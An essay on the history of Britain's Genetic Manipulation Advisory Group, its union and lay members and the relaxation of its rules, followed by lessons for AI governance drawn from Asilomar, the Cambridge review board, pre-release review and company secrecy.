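The government abolished GMAG when its members' terms ran out on 29 February 1984. Peter Brooke, a junior education minister, told MPs that expert advice was still needed but the arrangements had to suit new conditions, such as the growing use of large-scale industrial processes (Hansard). The new Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation (ACGM) came under the Health and Safety Commission instead of the education department. It dealt mainly with safety at work, though the ministers for health, the environment, agriculture and industry could also refer scientific questions to it.

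Employers and employees had seats on the ACGM alongside scientific and medical experts, but public-interest groups did not. Its first chairman was Sir Robert Williams, whose working party had designed GMAG. The drug industry's association had asked in 1978–79 for a technical committee run by the HSE, and it got something close to that, except that the unions remained.

The ACGM kept the Brenner method and continued to revise the guidance that laboratories used. Cottam's account of the three factors dates from around 1990, so GMAG's way of assessing risk lasted longer than both the group and the strict precautions it first recommended.

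### Had the danger shrunk, or had the pressure grown?

Brooke attributed the change to a growing consensus among experts that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared". Roy Curtiss, an American microbiologist and early advocate of caution, changed his mind after studying the laboratory strains of *E. coli*, and published his reasons. EMBO sponsored a direct test in which researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacterial plasmids and viruses, and measured how well the combinations infected mouse cells. None was as infective as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. By 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a history of later gene-editing policy, laboratory work had proved generally safe.

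Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, rejects this as an explanation. She argues that governments, companies, scientists and sections of the public settled the issue by pressing their interests, and that the technical problems were never resolved. On this view, a good deal of scientific uncertainty remained throughout, so nobody could determine the right policy from the evidence alone.

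The order of events gives her some support. In February 1976, EMBO's committee planned experiments to measure the risk, and at the same meeting declared that no one would need rules stricter than the forthcoming NIH guidelines. The committee was discussing the polyoma results by February 1980, more than a year after the NIH had relaxed its rules. An influential letter written after an American workshop at Falmouth in 1977 declared the *E. coli* work safe, but several participants said it overstated the agreement there. Tooze also acknowledged that many people on EMBO's side of the debate wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments themselves. They were therefore hardly neutral judges of the risk, though that does not mean they were wrong about it.

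The official account does not explain the response to Brenner's scheme, although it is fair to expect British and American rules to converge when both countries had access to the same evidence. GMAG had produced a method for turning evidence into containment levels, and the CBI asked for the American levels instead. EMBO likewise argued that stricter European rules would put European biologists at a disadvantage, which was a reason to match the NIH's rules whether or not the NIH had judged the risk correctly.

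The evidence made it reasonable to loosen the rules, and laboratory experience since then has been reassuring. But competition better explains why Britain loosened them when it did and why it aimed to match the NIH guidelines. Wright's argument is weaker if it implies that persistent uncertainty meant little had been learned. Curtiss's results and the Ascot discussion left some questions open, but they gave people better reasons for confidence than they had in 1974.

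### What the union seats changed

Accounts differ on why British controls were stricter than American ones before the two systems converged. *Molecular Politics* (Wright, 1994), a comparative history of the two countries, attributes much of the difference to the trade unionists on GMAG. Huzair points to the Robens report and the 1973 smallpox outbreak, which she argues made the experts think first about laboratory staff and made union involvement "inevitable".

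Neither explanation quite fits the dates, because Britain's system was stricter than the American one before any union nominee attended a GMAG meeting. The Williams working party, which had no union members, chose the tougher physical containment and the case-by-case review before GMAG existed, and the coverage of private companies came from the 1974 Act.

The unions probably slowed the relaxation. They could hold up a change they disliked while the chairman was willing to wait for them, and GMAG moved towards the American position soon after Henderson stopped waiting. But the NIH had published its own looser guidelines only a month before he took over, which gave British companies and scientists a stronger case for change at about the same time. The dates alone cannot show how much of the move was due to Henderson and how much to the NIH guidelines.

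Huzair's word "inevitable" is too strong. The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which had only expert members, operated under the same Act and after the same smallpox outbreak. Yet nobody offered a trade unionist a seat on it until December 1978, after the second outbreak, in Birmingham. The law gave the unions a recognised place in safety policy, but they still had to lobby for seats on GMAG.

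Employees had seats on the ACGM from its start in 1984, yet the controls on most laboratory work stayed relaxed. This is another reason to doubt that seats alone gave the unions influence. Any influence they had in 1977 and 1978 seems to have depended on the time they were given to consult as well as on their four votes.

### Seats and open meetings

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and public policy whom Huzair quotes, described American decision-making about risk as costly and confrontational but "unusually open to participation". In Europe, she wrote, such decisions remained "the preserve of experienced bureaucrats" and their usual advisers. Her contrast fits the public's ability to watch and comment much better than it fits committee membership. RAC meetings were relatively open, American law gave the public rights to official information, and Congress held hearings, whereas GMAG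 met in private. But scientific experts were a minority on GMAG from the start, while the RAC began as a committee of scientists.

Huzair reports Wright's view that even in the United States, public participation was largely an illusion before 1976, when the controversy spread beyond the scientists.

Openness sometimes worked against caution. Tooze used the hearing in December 1977 to argue for weaker rules, and scientists had the chance to defeat the proposed legislation because it was debated openly. Outsiders could see what the RAC was considering and object to it, but for most of this period few people from outside science had a vote.

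The outsiders on GMAG could vote, but almost nobody could see how they voted. They therefore depended on the chairman and on the organisations behind them. When Henderson cut short the consultations, the TUC could still speak for the union nominees, and employees kept their seats when the government redesigned the committee in 1984. The government removed the seats of the public-interest members, who had no comparable organisation.

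## What the group can and cannot teach about overseeing AI

Writers on AI governance often draw lessons from the recombinant DNA debate, but nearly all of them focus on Asilomar, where scientists drafted rules for their own work. They seem to have overlooked GMAG almost entirely, so any lessons it offers for AI have to be worked out from the group's record. The argument over Asilomar is still the place to start, because Asilomar's critics object to much the same thing that GMAG's mixed membership was supposed to prevent.

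### The argument over Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to the same Californian conference centre, where they drew up 23 voluntary principles. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, but AI companies carried on. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, point out that the biologists stopped work first and used the pause to agree on rules, whereas the call for an AI pause came six years after the principles.

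Asilomar is well regarded largely because people complied so well. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reports that many people consider the moratorium and the conference a success, and suggests that a similar model might suit AI that is easy to obtain but could be very dangerous. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes from Asilomar that oversight and innovation can coexist.

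Grace wrote *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, to find out whether anyone had succeeded at a similar task before. Grace found that the conference's organisers achieved their short-term goals. Scientists kept to the moratorium, the NIH adopted the guidelines, and even companies generally followed them. But the dangers turned out to be "close to non-existent", so the precautions were never really tested. The disabled bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed.

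Grace then asks how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. Suppose that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that better procedures halve the chance. The procedures would halve the amount of illness from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would delay disaster by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation. Containment that works fairly well therefore helps a lot against the first kind of accident and hardly at all against the second, and people disagree about which kind AI could cause.

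In 2015 Grace found two main differences between the recombinant DNA and AI cases. Eminent biologists had led the effort to address the risks of recombinant DNA, while few leading AI researchers were doing the same for AI. Asilomar also dealt with experiments that were already possible, whereas the concerns about AI involved dangers fifteen years away. Both differences have since shrunk. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

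The critics focus more on who ran Asilomar than on whether it worked. Stilgoe (2023), a professor of science and technology studies, objects that the people the rules would govern also set the agenda, and quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists were making public policy "in private". He thinks the 2017 AI meeting was more inclusive but still produced weak principles. Huzair describes lawyers at the 1975 conference warning the scientists that if they failed to agree on how to regulate themselves, federal agencies would step in and the public would probably get involved. Asilomar was therefore at least partly an attempt to avoid outside control.

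According to Yi, the biologist Roy Curtiss told an NIH hearing in 1976 that people might think researchers had a vested interest in the guidelines, and he suggested consulting a wider range of civic groups. Others at the hearing complained that the rules would not cover private research. The NIH still adopted guidelines much like those its experts had recommended.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has ended in "reactive distrust". Blue and Hogan go further and describe the AI principles as a way for industry to keep control of governance and distract from harms AI already causes. The charge of distraction is open to dispute, since a person can worry about surveillance and extinction at once. The charge about control does not depend on it, because somebody who thinks extinction is the main danger has just as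 much reason to object if developers alone decide how much risk is acceptable.

Paul Berg, who organised Asilomar, warned in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work out regulation with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" (quoted in Blue and Hogan). Companies already dominate the development of advanced AI, which makes his warning the most damaging objection to copying Asilomar.

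### The citizens' board in Cambridge

*We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, offers a different precedent from the same years. In June 1976, on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a special hearing on recombinant DNA. Vellucci, whose city is home to Harvard and MIT, told the hearing that everyone stood to be affected and that the public should take a major part in the debate.

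The city then set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, most of whose members, according to Grace, were not scientists. It held public meetings twice a week throughout the autumn. On some evenings researchers explained their planned experiments to people with no training in biology, and on others supporters of competing safety rules debated each other. The scientists had good reason to attend because the city council was threatening a complete ban if the board could not produce rules the council would accept.

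The board accepted that the research could go ahead but asked for more than the NIH did, including a permanent five-person biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. In February 1977 the council voted unanimously for an ordinance on the use of recombinant DNA in the city. Biotechnology companies soon gathered there, which Aidinoff and Kaiser partly credit to the clear rules and the trust that the process had built. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the ordinance evidently did not keep them away.

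GMAG first met in December 1976, while Cambridge was still working out its rules. The Cambridge board worked in public and wrote general rules that elected councillors then voted on, whereas GMAG spent seven years judging individual experiments in private, with access to industry's plans. The Cambridge model looks better for deciding what the rules should be, but GMAG's experience is much more useful for working out how outsiders can examine a company's confidential plans month after month.

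In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the same two historians conclude that self-policing by AI researchers will not be enough. Their example is the Cambridge board, but GMAG's history supports the same conclusion.

### Seats for the people at risk

GMAG's union members represented the people who handled the organisms. Laboratory technicians would probably have been the first people exposed in an accident, so the TUC's case for seats was easy to understand. AI has no single group in that position. The people most likely to be monitored by software at work, or to suffer when a stranger misuses a model, are not a developer's engineers. Most work for other employers or for nobody, and many live abroad.

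The TUC's own proposals on AI therefore deal with workplaces that use it. Its Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill of 2024 would regulate AI systems at work and give unions rights over their use, including a right to consultation, according to the law firm CMS. The TUC also wanted rules on AI monitoring of staff and changes to existing regulators (Hersey, 2025, *UK business would benefit from regime to protect workers from AI*). The TUC argues that employers should inform and consult workers through their union representatives, because workers cannot challenge an unfair decision if they do not know how the technology produced it.

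These rights would give a union some say over, for example, a program that sorts job applications, but not over whether a developer should train or release the underlying model. GMAG had the opposite limitation, because its regulations covered making organisms and left the use of the products to general law. A system for overseeing AI would need people from outside the industry both in decisions about training and releasing models and in decisions about using them, though they need not be the same people.

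GMAG's way of finding members is a better model for AI oversight than its list of members. The TUC nominated people who could go back to a large organisation for advice and support, and those seats survived the 1984 reorganisation. An AI body could ask unions, consumer groups and professional associations to nominate members in the same way. This is harder for the wider public, which has no organisation to nominate anyone. For GMAG, the education department chose the public-interest members itself, and it then dropped one of the most active.

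### Review before the work begins

Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, find that governments have usually required technologies to be approved before they reach the market if they use scarce public resources, or if their risks are systemic or could cause "deep regret". Medicines and tests of driverless cars on public roads need such approval. Governments did not require it for the internet, and Black and Murray feared that they would not require it for AI either.

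Australia still has something close to GMAG's arrangement for gene technology, and Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, recommends it as a model for AI law. The Gene Technology Act 2000 prohibits work with genetically modified organisms unless it falls into one of four permitted streams. An independent regulator assesses the risk and can attach conditions to a licence. The law applies as soon as somebody uses gene technology on an organism, before any product with a dangerous feature appears. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a review triggered by the start of a large training run.

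Yusoff criticises the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act for leaving providers to manage the risks of their own "high-risk" systems, with little public participation. The provider then holds the evidence and judges it first. In GMAG, by contrast, a company's competitors, a trade unionist and a philosopher could in principle see the proposal before work started.

GMAG's approach carries over to AI only in part. A biologist could tell GMAG in a few pages which gene would go into which bacterium. An AI developer cannot predict everything a model will be able to do, so a review before training would have to leave much of the judgement until the model exists. Developers also routinely change models after training them, whereas altering an experiment after GMAG had cleared it would have been an abuse. An AI body would therefore need the regular return visits that the British system lacked.

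The workload is harder to compare. Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, so a single committee might cope with reviewing the major models, as GMAG did with its early proposals. But each model would take far more work to review than a plasmid experiment, and the developer would be losing money while it waited.

GMAG also relied on learning from cases, which works best when mistakes are small and frequent. If all of its first 102 proposals had led to experiments that ended safely, the record would have ruled out only an accident rate above about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. That is not reassuring when a disaster could kill many people. Direct tests such as the polyoma experiment gave biologists a better reason for confidence. Without tests for the particular dangers, a good safety record would be equally weak grounds for relaxing controls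 on AI.

### Advice with a law behind it

The Health and Safety at Work Act gave GMAG's advice force, and this legal backing may be the easiest feature to adapt for AI. Parliament imposed a broad duty in 1974 without having to understand recombinant DNA, and a specialist group later worked out what the duty meant in that new field.

Black and Murray explain why AI needs this kind of backing. When a company's voluntary ethical commitment conflicts with its legal and commercial duties, it will usually put the legal duties first. They add that ethics codes work best in professions with long-standing norms and a licensing body, and that AI developers have neither.

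The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 was a law about workplaces, and its inspectors could see on a visit whether a laboratory had an airlock. Most of the harm that people fear from AI would happen far from the developer's offices, and visiting those offices might reveal little about it. A general duty on AI developers would have to cover the people their systems affect, and inspectors would need to be able to test the systems.

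### Company secrets

Few of GMAG's proposals needed special handling as commercial secrets, but in advanced AI nearly every important proposal would come from a company. If an AI body copied GMAG's procedure of December 1977, its union members might refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement and its industry members might have to leave the room, as happened at GMAG. These members would then miss most of the meetings, rather than the few they missed at GMAG.

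AI companies also have reasons for secrecy that drug companies lacked. Details of how to get round a model's safeguards could help criminals, and a thief who copied the model itself would have the whole product. Some information should stay within a small group. Aidinoff and Kaiser draw a warning from the history of nuclear weapons, where some secrecy was justified but officials also used the classification system to silence critics, whose lawyers often could not see the evidence against them.

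An AI body may be able to avoid part of GMAG's problem. GMAG had to know the design of an experiment to choose a containment category, and the design was often what the company wanted to hide. An AI company can sometimes share the results of safety tests without revealing how it built the model. Members could see which dangers the company tested for, who did the testing and what the results were. They would still have to take someone's word that the tests were good, so at least a few independent experts would need fuller access.

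An AI oversight body should also settle in advance when its members may speak out. GMAG's union members refused to sign a promise of silence, and the law's exception for risks to health came only later. An AI body would do better to have such an exception from the start and to state clearly that it covers company proposals.

### How much to discuss

GMAG confined itself to laboratory safety, which would be harder to defend for a body overseeing AI. The main risk of an experiment in 1977 was a containment failure, and the social effects of genetic engineering were mostly still to come. AI systems are already in use, and Blue and Hogan list harms that involve no escape or malfunction, including surveillance, worse inequality and the concentration of corporate power.

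Lie detectors are an example of what a narrow gatekeeper can miss. Issues in Science and Technology recounts how an American court refused polygraph evidence in the 1920s because scientists did not generally accept the method. The courts controlled only the use that came before them, and employers adopted the polygraph anyway. By 1983, job applicants and staff outside the federal government were taking more than a million tests a year.

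However, a single committee that tried to discuss everything from bioweapons to unemployment would probably do none of it well. Australia's gene law divides the work. According to Yusoff, it separates scientific risk assessment from political concerns and from ethical and community questions, and the regulator does not consider economic benefit when it analyses risk. Britain did not divide the work this way in GMAG's time.

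### Looser rules elsewhere

The competitive pressure that brought British controls into line with American ones is likely to be at least as strong for AI. A drug company that left Britain had to move laboratories and staff, whereas an AI developer can serve British customers from a data centre abroad.

In a discouraging example from Vermeer, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software for about two decades, but determined people got it anyway, and there is some evidence that American companies lost business to foreign rivals. Vermeer finds more generally that governments control physical things much more easily than information. On that view, the nearest equivalent of GMAG's laboratory is the data centre and its chips. The American government has already restricted exports of AI hardware.

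The pressure does not always lead to weaker rules. Cambridge set stricter rules than the NIH and kept its scientists. When Australia began planning AI legislation in 2023–24, it took much of its inspiration from the European Union, whose market is so large that other countries often follow its laws. Britain on its own is in a weaker position, as it was in 1979. GMAG offered Europe its risk scheme only after the American rules were established, which was probably too late.

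### The case against lay members

Laypeople can help oversee a technology they do not fully understand. The usual objection, that they lack the technical knowledge, was partly true of GMAG and would be truer of a committee that had to judge the details of an AI safety test. But the people in Cambridge, given a few months and researchers who had to answer their questions, produced rules that went beyond those of the NIH's experts. Since the 1970s, American law has also required the boards that review federally funded research on human subjects to include at least one member who represents non-scientific concerns, and Aidinoff and Kaiser note that this did not bring research to a stop. A lay member can notice that a company chose its own examiner without rerunning the test. Technical knowledge also does not guarantee a sound inspection, as the case of the Birmingham smallpox laboratory showed.

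Delay is a more serious objection. The Cambridge process took about eight months, and GMAG's first chairman often waited while the unions consulted. A company facing competitors would find such delays hard to bear before every release. The sensible reply is to consult widely on the rules and then apply them quickly. GMAG showed that rules can be applied quickly, since even its critics in industry admitted that it was fast.

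Companies will also fear leaks. The union that published the confidential smallpox report gave away no trade secrets, which is some reassurance, but a leak about a dangerous AI capability could do more harm than one about a hormone gene. That risk is a reason to limit who sees the most sensitive technical details, though outside members should still learn when a test has gone badly.

Lay members can also end up with no real influence. Blue and Hogan, who want much more public involvement, warn that it can become a procedure for its own sake and a substitute for real political argument. Union nominees may also have divided loyalties if their members' jobs depend on the company under review. And a government that appoints lay members can remove them, as happened again in British genetics after GMAG. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Government needs proper advisory committee to make ethical decisions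 in genetics policy* (2015), a lay member who served on the Human Genetics Commission from 2006 to 2012 complains that the government replaced it with a committee of experts. Fixed terms, published criteria for appointment and a right to publish dissent would make it harder for a government to remove lay members quietly.
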